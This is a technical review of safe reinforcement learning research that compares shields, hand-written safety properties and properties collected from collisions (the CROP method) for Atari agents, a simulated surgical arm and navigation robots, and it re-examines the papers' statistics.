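The shield reduced violations during training from 11,726 to 8,579 in Assault and from 15,697 to 4,889 in Seaquest, the submarine game. The best score rose in Assault but fell from 11,400 to 7,040 in Seaquest, a larger loss than the paper's description of "comparable performance" suggests. The researchers trained each agent only once and call the results preliminary.

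The same two researchers extended the method to five games and a newer world model. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also tested a constrained method, the Lagrangian one, for comparison. They counted the violations over ten million steps:

| Game | No safety method | Shield with world model | Constrained method |
|---|---|---|---|
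| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 |

The shield reduced violations in all five games, by between 21% and 97%, while the constrained method increased them in two. Even with the shield, every agent committed more than 10,000 violations. Some of these are unavoidable, because the world model starts untrained and can't predict anything until it has been trained on enough play. In Enduro, a racing game, older agents with no safety method had fewer violations than the shielded one. Each number again comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

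Goodall and Belardinelli also prove that the shield's risk estimates are reliable if the world model is accurate enough. For a look-ahead of 30 steps and the error margin used in the experiments, the proof requires that in every state, the predicted distribution over next states is within 0.003 of the true one in total variation, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. They admit that this assumption is strong, and they don't test whether it holds for the games.

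Even with a learned model, someone has to decide what counts as unsafe. Between their two papers, Goodall and Belardinelli changed one of the rules for Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. The earlier rule treats surfacing with divers on board and plenty of oxygen as unsafe unless all six places are full, because surfacing early makes the game unnecessarily hard. The later rule allows the submarine to surface whenever it has a diver. Both rules are reasonable, but they classify different states as unsafe.

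A more recent method, from *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is also meant to work without being given a model. It estimates the model from the agent's experience and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

### A surgical arm trained on part of a list

The Atari agents were not trained on the list used to test them. To see what an incomplete list does in training, researchers have to leave some rules out of training and then test the agent on those rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi and colleagues, 2021) did this with a simulated surgical arm.

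Tissue retraction means pulling tissue aside to expose what lies underneath. In the simulation, the arm approaches the fat covering a kidney, grasps the fat and lifts it to reveal a tumour. The network receives the gripper's state, the positions of the instrument's tip and the current target, and the distance between them. Each action can move the tip by half a millimetre along an axis.

The researchers defined a safe workspace with 11 limits along the x, y and z axes. Five apply while the arm is approaching the fat and six while it is lifting it. The workspace keeps the arm away from hard structures such as the ribs and spine. It does not cover collisions with soft tissue near the tumour, so even the full list leaves out some possible harm by design.

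During training, an agent lost one point whenever it left the workspace or the arm touched an organ. This was a heavy penalty because the task reward ranged from −1 to 0 per step. After training, Pore and colleagues used formal verification to calculate a violation value for each limit, which is the share of the limit's region where the network chooses the forbidden movement.

They trained one agent on all 11 limits, one on none, and one on each of three partial lists. List A contains the two x limits and the y limit for the approach. List B contains the two z limits for the approach and the upper x limit for lifting. List C contains the other five limits for lifting. The first column of figures below gives the paper's overall averages, and the other two give averages calculated from its results for individual limits.

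| Limits used in training | All 11 limits | Omitted limits only | Same omitted limits, agent trained on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 3.07% | – | – |
| None | 27.02% | 27.02% | 27.02% |
| List A | 14.52% | 20.0% | 24.8% |
| List B | 19.65% | 25.2% | 23.2% |
| List C | 15.24% | 27.7% | 35.2% |

The full list reduced the average violation value by almost 90% and barely affected performance on the task. Starting from a grid of positions, the agent with the full list scored 0.41 for exposing the tumour, compared with 0.42 for the agent with no list.

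Partial lists improved the overall average, but nearly all of the improvement was on the limits they included. On the omitted limits, the three agents with partial lists had an average violation value of 24%, compared with 27% for the agent without a list, so learning to respect some walls of the workspace helped them very little with the others.

### Large changes on the omitted limits

These averages conceal much larger changes on individual limits, in both directions:

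| Omitted limit | List used in training | With that list | With no list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper z, approach | A | 100% | 29.8% |
| Lower x, lifting | B | 100% | 11.3% |
| Upper x, approach | B | 51.2% | 7.6% |
| Upper y, lifting | A | 49.2% | 0% |
| Lower z, approach | A | 0% | 61.5% |
| Lower y, lifting | A | 0% | 75.0% |

The agent trained on list A chose the forbidden movement everywhere in the region for the upper z limit, while the agent without a list did so in less than a third of it. List B had an even larger effect on the lower x limit for lifting. But list A eliminated violations of two omitted limits that the agent without a list broke in most of the region. The three partial lists omitted 22 limits in total, counting a limit once for each list that left it out. The violation value rose in 6 of these cases, fell in 10 and stayed the same in 6.

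Pore and colleagues suggest that the agents may have compensated. An arm that is penalised for going too far along one axis may learn a detour along another that carries no penalty. This is plausible, since the arm still has to reach the tumour and can only choose among a few directions. If this explanation is right, an incomplete list can make an agent more dangerous, in the ways the list leaves out, than having no list. The researchers say that the high values need further investigation.

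Chance could also explain this pattern. The paper gives one set of violation values per list, and two agents trained in the same way can end up with quite different policies. This matters most in parts of the workspace that an agent rarely visits. Training does little to shape the network's choice there, so the same action may rank highest across the whole region. The violation value is then 100% if that action is the forbidden one and 0% otherwise. Telling the two explanations apart would require training many agents on each list. If list A nearly always led to violations of the upper z limit, compensation would be the better explanation.

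Most of the violations that remained with the full list concerned the lower x limit for the approach, which had a violation value of 24.4%. Pore and colleagues attribute this to the spine, which lies in that direction and has a complicated shape. But the agent trained on list A, which includes the same limit, never violated it. The spine was the same for both agents, so either the additional limits made this one harder to learn or the two training runs happened to turn out differently.

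Training time also matters. The researchers tested the agent with the full list halfway through training, after 400 of about 800 epochs. Its average violation value was 39.31%, compared with 27.02% for the fully trained agent without a list. It had learned to approach the tumour but not yet to lift the tissue safely. The comparison is uneven because the agent without a list had twice as much training, but it shows that an agent may not have learned a rule even when the rule is on its list.

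The paper states that the agents with partial lists never violated the limits used in their training, but its detailed results show that the agent with list B violated one of its own limits in 14.3% of the region and the agent with list C violated one of its own in 1.6%. These discrepancies are small compared with the changes on the omitted limits.

The violation value does not show how likely a violation is during an operation, because it does not account for how often the arm visits each state. Pore and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on the probability of a violation, but an arm that spent all its time in the 3% of states where it chooses the forbidden movement would violate the property at every step.

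Here the violation value probably overstates how often the agent would behave unsafely in practice. Pore and colleagues recorded the states that the agent with the full list passed through in 1,000 simulated runs and compared them with the states in which verification had found violations. The two sets hardly overlapped. Most violations occurred when the tip was low on the y axis and still far from its target, which was rare in normal runs. However, the comparison covers only two of the network's inputs, and an unexpected disturbance could still push the arm into such a state. The researchers don't report how often the agents with partial lists left the workspace in practice, so it is unknown whether an agent with a violation value of 100% on an omitted limit would have had many collisions or none.

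The researchers had already identified the omitted limits as dangers, and these limits were walls of the same workspace as the listed ones. A danger that no expert has thought of may have much less in common with those on the list. Because partial lists gave so little protection against the opposite wall, there is little reason to expect them to protect against an entirely different kind of danger. This inference rests on a handful of agents in one simulated task.

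### Choosing among trained policies

Engineers can also use hand-written properties to select policies, by training many, verifying each one and keeping those that pass. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* with 780 policies for a TurtleBot3 robot with seven laser beams. All 780 had reached their target in at least 96% of attempts during training, so there was no obvious reason to prefer one to another.

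Three of the six properties on the list concerned collisions. They required the robot not to drive forward when an obstacle was less than 18.5 cm away straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right, as long as it had room to turn. The other three concerned endless loops, in which the robot keeps turning on the spot.

Verification showed that 752 of the 780 policies violated at least one of the collision properties. Including the loops raised the number of failures to 778. The two policies that passed were both trained with PPO, one of the three training algorithms in the study.

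These numbers make the policies look worse than they are, because a policy fails if even one combination of sensor readings leads to the wrong choice, however rarely the robot would meet it. But the researchers excluded borderline cases by counting a violation only when the network scored the forbidden action highest by a clear margin. They also reproduced some of the failures on a real robot.

Ordinary testing would have missed many of these faults. Amir and colleagues also looked for collisions with a faster method, which starts from one input and changes it step by step to provoke an error. It found 1,421 violations of the collision properties, while formal verification found 2,126. More training did not reliably fix the faults. The researchers saved each policy at five stages of training, and some policies satisfied a loop property at an early stage but violated it later.

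The figures also provide a small test of an incomplete list. An engineer who had thought only of collisions would have accepted 28 policies, but 26 of them violated at least one loop property and so could get stuck. Selecting policies by the collision properties therefore did little to prevent loops. Loops and collisions are very different faults, though, and a policy that passes three collision tests might well do better on a fourth collision test than these policies did on loops.

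The two remaining policies passed all six tests but were not equally useful. One would drive forward with an obstacle 42 cm ahead, while the other would not if an obstacle was closer than 88 cm. A robot using the more cautious policy could have trouble reaching a target near a wall.

Properties that cover a sequence of actions also take much longer to check. The collision properties concern a single step, and the verifier usually needed seconds for each. Checking a full turn of 12 steps usually took hours, and nearly a tenth of all checks reached the 12-hour time limit. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes the same trade-off across the field, with more complex specifications usually making verification harder to scale and requiring stronger assumptions about the environment and the policy.

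In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of selection for a simulated endoscope, a camera that travels through the colon. They trained 5,000 policies, kept the 300 with the highest success rates and verified them against four properties. Three passed, and the paper calls them "entirely safe".

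That description holds only for the regions the four properties cover. The network receives the camera image as a grid of 16 squares, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. A bright row or column at one edge of the image means the wall is close on that side, and the policy must not steer towards it. The pre-conditions require the bright squares to be between 0.8 and 1 and the others to be between 0 and 0.6. The four properties cover about 14 in a million possible inputs. Many of the remaining inputs never occur in a real colon, and many others are harmless. But none of the properties covers an image with even one square at a brightness of 0.7, or one in which the wall is close both above and to the left.

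## How properties are generated from collisions during training

When a robot crashes in a state that no property covers, the crash shows what was missing from the list. Marzari and colleagues used this idea in their 2023 navigation paper to build a method called CROP (Collection and Refinement of Online Properties). "Online" means that the program writes the properties while the agent trains. Marchesini and colleagues, an overlapping team, had already supplemented their hand-written list by adding a property of fixed size after an unsafe event. CROP starts with no list, keeps several properties at once and merges those that describe similar crashes.

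### From a crash to a property

In every attempt, the program goes through these steps:

1. It empties its set of properties.
2. The robot drives until the environment returns a positive cost, which means that the robot has hit something.
3. The program goes back one step, to the state just before the crash and the action the robot took there. It puts a small interval around each input value and writes a property that forbids this action in the resulting region.
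4. It looks in the set for a similar property with the same forbidden action. If it finds one, it merges the two. If not, it adds the new property.
5. It estimates the violation value of the current set by sampling, with 10,000 random states per property, and subtracts the result from the reward.

In these simulated arenas, the robot keeps driving after a crash, so each further crash can add a property to the set. If the first crash ended the attempt, the set would never hold more than one property and there would be nothing to merge.

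The property describes the state before the crash because the robot could still have chosen differently there. This makes sense for a slow robot that can stop or turn within one step, but less sense for a fast car. A car that skids into a wall was probably braking in its last step, and CROP would then forbid braking. Similarly, if a moving obstacle runs into a robot that is standing still, the new property forbids standing still, although every other action might have been worse.

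### Why the interval extends only towards smaller readings

For an input value xᵢ, the interval runs from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ, where ε is a small number. If ε is 0.05, a front reading of 0.05 becomes the interval from 0 to 0.05, and a side reading of 0.6 becomes the interval from 0.55 to 0.6.

Marzari and colleagues do not justify the formula, but it has an obvious justification for laser readings, where a smaller value means a closer obstacle. If driving forward from 0.05 ended in a crash, driving forward from 0.03 would have too. The crash does not show whether driving forward from 0.08 would have been safe. The same reasoning applies to the beams that played no part in the crash, at least when obstacles are fixed, because bringing another obstacle closer would not have prevented the crash.

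This argument would justify much larger regions. For example, a robot with five beams might drive forward and crash when its readings are 0.9, 0.5, 0.05, 0.6 and 0.8. If every interval extended down to zero, the region would be about 35,000 times as large as with intervals 0.05 wide, and driving forward would still be unsafe everywhere in it. CROP starts with a small region and widens it in the merging step.

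The argument also depends on what the input measures. CROP uses the same formula for the target's distance and heading, although smaller values of these are no more dangerous than larger ones. For an input such as speed, the interval should extend upwards. Even choosing the interval's direction therefore requires some knowledge of the robot's sensors.

### How the first property enters the set

Marzari and colleagues present CROP as pseudocode. After a crash, the pseudocode loops through the properties already in the set and compares each with the new one. The instruction to add the new property is inside this loop. But the pseudocode has just emptied the set, so the loop has nothing to go through and CROP, taken literally, would never add a property. Their program evidently did collect properties, since they counted them during training, so it must add the first one without a comparison.

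A later method, from *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Liu and colleagues, 2024), shows how this probably works. It also builds a region from each unsafe event, but it starts some new attempts in these regions so that the agent can practise where it has failed before. The probability of starting in one falls during training. As outlined in the paper, the method creates a region, merges it with a similar one if there is one, and stores the result in either case. The first region is therefore stored even though the set is empty, and a later region is stored even if it resembles none of the others.

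Another condition in CROP's loop cannot be right as printed. It restricts the loop to properties whose pre-condition already contains the new state. The old and new intervals then overlap for every input, because both contain the new reading. As the next step shows, overlapping properties always count as similar, so the similarity rule would have no effect. The working program presumably compares the new property with every stored property that forbids the same action, and the examples below assume this.

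### When two properties count as similar

Two crashes into the same kind of obstacle rarely produce the same readings. The robot may drive straight into a box beside a wall one time and in an open room the next, but that difference hardly matters. The similarity rule therefore depends mainly on dangerously short readings. It uses a danger interval, ψ, which runs from 0 to 0.09 in the paper's example, and a threshold, β, of 0.1.

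Two properties are not similar if there is at least one input for which both of these conditions hold:

- In at least one of the two properties, the interval for this input lies entirely inside the danger interval.
- The gap between the two properties' intervals for this input is greater than the threshold.

If no input meets both conditions, the properties are similar. In symbols, with Pᵢ and P′ᵢ for the intervals of input i:

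P ≁ P′ ⇔ there is an i with (Pᵢ ⊆ ψ or P′ᵢ ⊆ ψ) and gap(Pᵢ, P′ᵢ) > β

The gap is the smallest distance between a value in one interval and a value in the other, so it is zero when the intervals overlap. In an example from the CROP paper, one property has an obstacle very close along a beam on the left, and the other has open space there. The gap is 0.86, far above the 0.1 threshold, so the program keeps both properties even though both forbid driving forward.

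If a crash involves an obstacle that no beam has hit, such as a thin chair leg, all the readings may be long. Under the rule, two crashes with only long readings always count as similar, however different the surroundings, because none of their intervals lies inside the danger interval. As printed, the rule also covers the two target inputs, so a heading of 0.05 would count as dangerous even though it only describes where the target is.

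### A worked example

Suppose a robot with five beams has to drive through a gap between two boxes. The gap is wide enough if the robot goes through the middle. On its first attempt, the robot is too far to the left and hits the left box, and later it is too far to the right and hits the right box. It is driving forward both times.

The table shows the two properties with an ε of 0.05. It leaves out the target inputs, as Marzari and colleagues do in their illustrations of similarity and merging.

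| Beam | Reading before crash 1 | Interval 1 | Reading before crash 2 | Interval 2 | Gap | Merged interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 0.90 | 0.85–0.90 | 0.70 | 0.65–0.70 | 0.15 | 0.65–0.90 |
| Left | 0.05 | 0–0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.05 | 0–0.15 |
| Front | 0.80 | 0.75–0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65–0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65–0.80 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.05 | 0–0.05 | 0.05 | 0–0.15 |
| Far right | 0.60 | 0.55–0.60 | 0.90 | 0.85–0.90 | 0.25 | 0.55–0.90 |

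Only the left and right beams have an interval inside the danger interval. The gap for both is 0.05, below the threshold. The outermost beams have larger gaps, but the program ignores them because no obstacle is close on those beams in either crash. The two properties are therefore similar, and the program merges them by taking the lower of the two lower bounds and the higher of the two upper bounds for each beam.

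Each original region is 0.05 wide in all five dimensions. The merged region is 5, 3, 3, 3 and 7 times as wide in those dimensions, so its volume is 945 times that of either original. When the program draws 10,000 random states from the merged region to estimate the violation value, only about 21 will come from the two original regions next to the actual crashes.

Part of this growth is useful. The merged region includes states where the left and right readings are both 0.05. The gap in these states is probably too narrow for the robot, and the property now covers them even though the robot has never tried such a gap.

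But the merged region also includes the state with readings of 0.80, 0.10, 0.75, 0.10 and 0.70. In this state, the robot is in the middle of the gap and can drive straight through. Neither original property covered this state, but the merged one forbids driving forward in it. If driving forward is safe whenever the left and right readings are both above 0.08, then 22% of the merged region is safe, and a policy that drives forward in exactly those states has a violation value of 0.22 for this property. Training with this penalty would lead the robot to avoid the gap.

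A third crash could enlarge the region further. The merged intervals for the left and right beams run from 0 to 0.15, so they no longer lie inside the danger interval. If the robot then drives into a chair leg between two beams, with all five readings at 0.90, neither property has an interval inside the danger interval, so the two count as similar and are merged. The left and right intervals now run from 0 to 0.90, and the region is another 60 times larger, covering many states in which the robot has plenty of room. This follows from the published rule, but the rule does not establish how often it happens in practice, and the set never lasts longer than one attempt.

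The rule in ε-retrain is stricter. It measures the distance between two intervals [a, b] and [c, d] as

max(|a − c|, |b − d|)

and merges two regions only if this distance is within the threshold for every input. With a threshold of 0.1, the two crashes at the gap would stay separate, because their far-left intervals are 0.20 apart. A region that is too broad also does less damage in ε-retrain. An attempt may start from a harmless place and teach the agent little, but the agent doesn't lose reward for a correct action.

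### The penalty and the reset

As printed, CROP computes the penalty only after a crash, so a robot has to hit something before it can be penalised. With a hand-written list, a robot can lose reward for a bad policy near a wall before it has touched the wall.

Marzari and colleagues empty the set of properties at the start of each attempt because it would otherwise grow very large for an agent that crashes often. The penalty then depends only on crashes in the current attempt. Emptying the set also removes properties that merging has made too broad, but whatever the agent has learned from them, good or bad, stays in its network's weights.

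The disadvantage is that coverage goes back to zero with each new attempt. If the robot hit a box in the last attempt and heads for the same box again, no property covers the situation. ε-retrain keeps its regions for the whole of training and merges them to limit their number. When training ends, however, CROP's set contains only properties from crashes in the last attempt. Although the program has collected properties throughout training, it leaves no finished list that an engineer could read, correct or give to someone else.

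### What people still choose by hand

CROP spares the expert from describing each dangerous situation, but several decisions remain:

- Someone has to define the cost signal, which determines what counts as a crash or other unsafe event.
- Someone has to set the interval size ε. Marzari and colleagues describe it as an arbitrarily small starting value that merging will adjust.
- The danger interval requires a judgement about which readings are dangerously short.
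- The threshold decides how readily properties merge. Marzari and colleagues chose 0.1 as a compromise between the number of properties and the information they give the agent.
- Someone has to decide when to empty the set.

They stress that ε needs no knowledge of the task, unlike the 0.05 in the hand-written rule. This is true of ε, but setting the danger interval still requires much of that knowledge. A limit of 0.09 is sensible only for a robot with a certain size, speed and laser range. For a four-legged robot, the designer would again have to say which knee angles are dangerous. ε-retrain has no danger interval and compares all inputs alike, which makes it easier to apply to legged robots. In his 2026 thesis, Marzari still lists the area size, the similarity threshold and the smallest unsafe interval among his symbols. He claims that automatic collection reduces the reliance on hand-designed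 specifications, not that it replaces them.

CROP's robot has six separate actions, so it is clear which one to forbid. A drone with continuous controls never repeats exactly the same motor command, so forbidding one exact command would be useless. For their simulated drone, Marchesini and colleagues instead forbade actions similar to the one that had led to the unsafe state, "up to decimal precision". With continuous controls, a person must also decide how similar an action must be to be forbidden.

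The cost signal matters most because no property can be generated without it. A simulator can detect when two objects touch, so collisions are easy to report. In two of the ε-retrain paper's tasks, the unsafe event is a running robot exceeding a speed limit, which the benchmark's designers had to choose. If a robot frightens someone by passing too close, that event will never produce a property unless somebody has decided that it is harmful and found a way to detect it. CROP replaces the list of dangerous situations, but someone still has to define harm.

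### Hand-written and collected properties compared

| | Hand-written | Collected |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | Size, speed and turning distance of the robot, and the obstacles it will meet | A signal for every kind of harm, and the settings for intervals and merging |
| Harm before the rule exists | None | At least one crash, and more if the program empties the set |
| Readability | Usually a short English sentence | An interval for every input and a forbidden action |
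| Fit to the agent's own mistakes | As good as the expert's foresight | Close, since each property starts from a real mistake |
| Over-generalisation | An expert makes the intervals too wide | Merging adds states that nobody has checked |
| Several unsafe actions in one state | One property for each, all in force from the start | One crash for each |
| Verification after training | Possible for the whole list | Possible if the program has saved the properties |

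Collisions matter less in a simulator, where a crash uses only a little computing time and the program can collect thousands of them. A surgical arm cannot safely learn the position of a patient's spine by touching it. Training the arm in a simulator first helps, but only with dangers that the simulator contains. If a simulated room has no chair legs, a robot trained there will never collect a property about them, whereas an expert who has seen a chair can at least try to write one.

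Experts also need less knowledge to write properties for a simple robot than the criticism of hand-written lists suggests. For the TurtleBot3, one measured distance was enough to write the rule about obstacles in front. Marchesini and colleagues assume that designers have such knowledge and argue that this is typically true in safety-critical work. The assumption seems fair for an industrial robot whose manufacturer knows its braking distance, but it fails for their drone, whose properties they found too hard to write by hand.

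A collected property is harder to read than a hand-written one. The CROP paper shows a merged property for a robot with five beams. Its intervals are 0.75 to 0.9, 0.7 to 0.9, 0 to 0.06, 0 to 0.07 and 0.25 to 0.7, and it forbids driving forward. With some effort, a reader can tell that there is an obstacle ahead and slightly to one side, but it is less clear whether the last interval matters or only reflects where the robot happened to crash. When an expert writes 0 to 1 for that beam, the reader knows that its reading is irrelevant. The robot in the CROP experiments has 23 inputs, so a reader would have to work this out for many more intervals.

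Collected properties have the advantage of coming from the agent's actual behaviour. CROP finds a habit of clipping corners the first time it causes a crash, even if no expert would have expected it. The properties also change as the policy does.

Verification works the same way for hand-written and generated properties, since each consists of a region and a forbidden action. But CROP leaves no list of generated properties to verify. Marzari and colleagues instead compared the finished policies using five hand-written properties from earlier work, so the evaluation still relied on experts, although CROP is meant to work without them. This was a reasonable way to judge all the training methods by the same standard, but it cannot show whether the agent has learned to respect the properties it collected.

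The ε-retrain paper verified three representative regions collected for the navigation robot, measuring the share of each region in which the finished policy would crash. A region doesn't specify what the robot must avoid, so the lowest forward and turning speeds that would cause a collision there had to be worked out first, which meant that this check also involved expert knowledge.

A long list of collected properties can still be practical to check. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares methods that find the part of a region where a network violates a property. On one aircraft task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one, RF-ProVe, found about 90% of the violating part in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. RF-ProVe's slowest task took 66 seconds. At that speed, checking 1,000 saved properties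 would take about 18 hours, which is acceptable for a one-off check.

Even a perfect result would cover only single decisions, so it would not rule out a collision several steps later, as Bak and Tran found for the ACAS Xu networks. This limits both kinds of list, but it affects collected properties more because they always concern the last step before the crash. An expert can write a rule for an earlier moment, such as slowing down before a blind corner.

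Marchesini and colleagues call hand-written properties "still crucial" for states with several unsafe actions, such as a corner where the robot must neither drive forward nor turn left. A robot that learns from crashes drives forward, hits the wall and loses reward for that action. It is then more likely to turn left, and no property in the set covers that action until the robot has hit the other wall too. Marchesini and colleagues avoid part of this problem by combining hand-written properties, which apply from the first step, with a generated property that helps where the hand-written ones have a gap. CROP has no hand-written properties, so the robot must hit both walls in the same attempt before its set prohibits both actions.

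## Training comparisons of hand-written and collected properties

Researchers can compare hand-written and collected lists of properties by training agents that differ only in which list they use, then counting collisions. Three studies by an overlapping group of researchers come close to this. Marzari and Marchesini contributed equally to the two from 2023, and both also co-wrote the third, from 2025. In all three, the violation value is a penalty on the agent's reward during training.

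### A mixed list

Marchesini and colleagues trained their wheeled robot with a list of three hand-written rules about obstacles in front, to the left and to the right. After an unsafe event, the list also included one generated property of fixed size.

The researchers trained robots in four arenas. The obstacles were either fixed or moving, and a collision either ended the attempt or let the robot drive on through the obstacle. The main comparison was between four agents, all trained with PPO, a common algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update. One agent had no safety method, one had a plain collision penalty, one had the violation penalty with the mixed list, and one used the Lagrangian constrained method. They trained each agent ten times from different random starts. They set the constrained agent's cost limit to the average cost of the agent with the plain penalty,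 so that the two aimed at a similar level of safety.

In the arenas with passable obstacles, the agent with no safety method reached the most targets and had the most collisions. The constrained agent mostly stayed within its limit but reached the fewest targets, and it never learned to navigate effectively among moving obstacles. The agent with the mixed list matched or beat the agent with the plain penalty on both targets reached and collisions. Its violation value at the end of training was about 2.2 percentage points lower with fixed obstacles and 4.6 points lower with moving ones.

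Formal verification of the finished policies gave the same order, but less clearly. With fixed obstacles, the violation values of the three hand-written properties add up to 1.11 for the mixed list and 1.21 for the plain penalty. With moving obstacles, they add up to 0.31 and 0.44. Results varied a lot across the ten runs. On the rule against driving forward among moving obstacles, for example, the mixed list averaged 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the plain penalty 0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.23. The constrained agent did better than both on this rule, with 0.08. With fixed obstacles, the paper gives the constrained agent a total of 1.21, but the agent's three values add up to 1.17, which would put it ahead of the plain penalty.

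### Unsafe states that matched no hand-written property

Marchesini and colleagues also trained a version of the agent with only the three hand-written properties. For both versions, they counted how many properties on the list applied to each unsafe state the robot entered. With only the hand-written properties, the average was below one.

The unsafe states matched fewer than one property on average, so some must have matched none. This is direct evidence of gaps in the list. The average also sets an upper limit on the share of unsafe states that matched any property. For example, if six out of ten unsafe states match one property, one matches two and three match none, the average is 0.8, but only 70% of the states match a property.

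That share does not measure the list's coverage, because it includes only the unsafe states that these agents reached in one arena with fixed obstacles, and their training influenced which states they reached. An agent that loses reward for breaking the three rules should gradually stop having the accidents they describe. Its remaining accidents will increasingly be of other kinds, so the average could fall even though the list is working well.

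The average can also overstate the list's coverage. Coverage concerns pairs of states and actions, but the program checks only whether the robot's state satisfies a pre-condition, not whether the robot took the forbidden action. Suppose the robot drives forward and clips a box with its right front corner while a wall is close on its left. The program counts this as a match with the rule against turning left, although obeying that rule would not have prevented the crash.

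Robots could drive through the obstacles in this arena, so some of the unsafe states may be ones in which the robot was already partly inside an obstacle. The three rules were not written for that situation.

With the generated property added, every unsafe state matched at least one property. This was guaranteed because the program builds the property around the state in which the accident happened, so it does not show that the property would have covered the next accident. The paper's main text compares the two versions only by the number of matching properties, not by collisions, so it does not show how much safer the generated property made the robot.

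### The mixed list in an unseen arena

Marchesini and colleagues tested the best model from each run in a larger arena, six metres square, with fixed and moving obstacles of different shapes, to see how well the agents coped with new surroundings. The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations over the ten runs. The last column gives the average number of collisions divided by the average number of targets.

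| Agent | Targets reached | Collisions (cost) | Collisions per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 10.0 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Plain collision penalty | 6.4 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 8.3 | 4.0 |
| Violation penalty, mixed list | 7.7 ± 0.2 | 17.9 ± 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Constrained method | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 18.2 ± 2.5 | 7.3 |

The agent with the mixed list had 30% fewer collisions than the one with the plain penalty and reached more targets. The constrained agent had almost as few collisions, but mainly because it reached only a third as many targets.

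With only ten runs per agent, a difference of this size could be due to chance. Welch's test is a standard way to check this when the two groups vary by different amounts. It divides the difference between the averages by its standard error:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here x̄ is a group's average, s its standard deviation and n its number of runs. For the plain penalty and the mixed list, the averages differ by 7.6, with a standard error of 2.65, so t is about 2.9. With these run counts and standard deviations, t has to exceed about 2.25 to be significant at the 5% level, so the mixed list's advantage is unlikely to be due to luck.

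This result supports the mixed list over a plain collision penalty. It provides little evidence about whether hand-written or generated properties are more valuable, because the agent had both.

### A drone with generated properties only

Marchesini and colleagues used only the generated property for their simulated drone, with a region of size 0.05 around the unsafe state. The task, Safe-DroneRun, comes from a standard set of safety benchmarks. The researchers again trained each agent ten times.

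The constrained agent struggled to keep its cost below the limit of 20 and earned less reward than the agents with penalties. The agent with the violation penalty balanced reward and cost best. The researchers kept the training settings from the navigation experiments, so they had not tuned them to favour the new method on the drone. However, these settings may not have suited the constrained method, which is sensitive to how fast its penalty weight changes.

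The drone example shows that generated properties can be useful where experts cannot write any. There was no hand-written list to compare them with, so it does not show whether they would do better than one.

### Collected properties on their own

The CROP study by Marzari and colleagues made the missing comparison between hand-written and collected properties by training four agents. The first used CROP, which starts with no list and builds properties from the collisions in each attempt. The second used a hand-written list of the usual rules about obstacles in front and to the sides, plus rules for the rear. The third had the plain collision penalty, and the fourth used the constrained method. No agent used a mixed list, although the earlier results would have made it an obvious candidate.

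The robots trained among either fixed or moving obstacles, with ten runs per method. Within each run, all four agents faced the same random obstacle movements, which makes the comparison fairer. The constrained agent's cost limit was the average cost of the penalty-based agents, which was 5 with fixed obstacles and 12 with moving ones.

With fixed obstacles, the CROP agent reached the most targets and had the fewest collisions during training. Its violation value was 5.87 percentage points lower than that of the agent with the plain penalty, but only 0.09 points lower than that of the agent with the hand-written list. With moving obstacles, its targets and collisions were better than the others' or comparable. Marzari and colleagues then tested all the agents in an arena they had not trained in:

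| Agent | Targets reached | Collisions (cost) | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROP | 8.8 ± 0.8 | 1.8 ± 0.9 | 1.3 ± 0.6 |
| Hand-written list | 8.2 ± 0.6 | 84.9 ± 28.6 | 79.7 ± 30.7 |
| Plain collision penalty | 8.4 ± 1.5 | 2.4 ± 0.5 | 2.1 ± 0.5 |
| Constrained method | 4.0 ± 0.9 | 2.1 ± 1.6 | 1.8 ± 1.3 |

They conclude that CROP navigates better than the plain penalty and the constrained method and is also safer. On collisions, the evidence for this is weak. The calculation for CROP and the plain penalty goes as follows:

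- The difference between the averages is 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6 collisions.
- The standard error is √(0.9²/10 + 0.5²/10) = √0.106 ≈ 0.326.
- t is therefore 0.6 / 0.326 ≈ 1.84.
- Welch's formula gives about 14 degrees of freedom, for which t would have to exceed 2.14.

The difference is not significant at the 5% level. If the two methods were equally safe, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 more collisions with CROP to 1.3 fewer. A one-sided test of whether CROP is better would be barely significant, but choosing that test after seeing the results would be hard to defend.

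CROP may still be safer than the plain penalty. If the true difference and spreads match those in the table, a study would need about 24 runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The difference in targets, 8.8 against 8.4, is even less certain, with a t of about 0.7. CROP's advantage over the constrained method is clear in targets but not in collisions.

CROP and the plain penalty differ significantly in the violation column (t of about 3.2), but it isn't clear what this difference means because the paper doesn't specify which properties it used to calculate each agent's value.

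### The 84.9 collisions

The agent with the hand-written list collided 47 times as often as the CROP agent and 35 times as often as the one with the plain penalty. If the figure is right, it is by far the strongest result against hand-written lists in any of these studies. Marzari and colleagues don't discuss it. Their comment on the table leaves out the agent with the hand-written list and compares CROP only with the other two.

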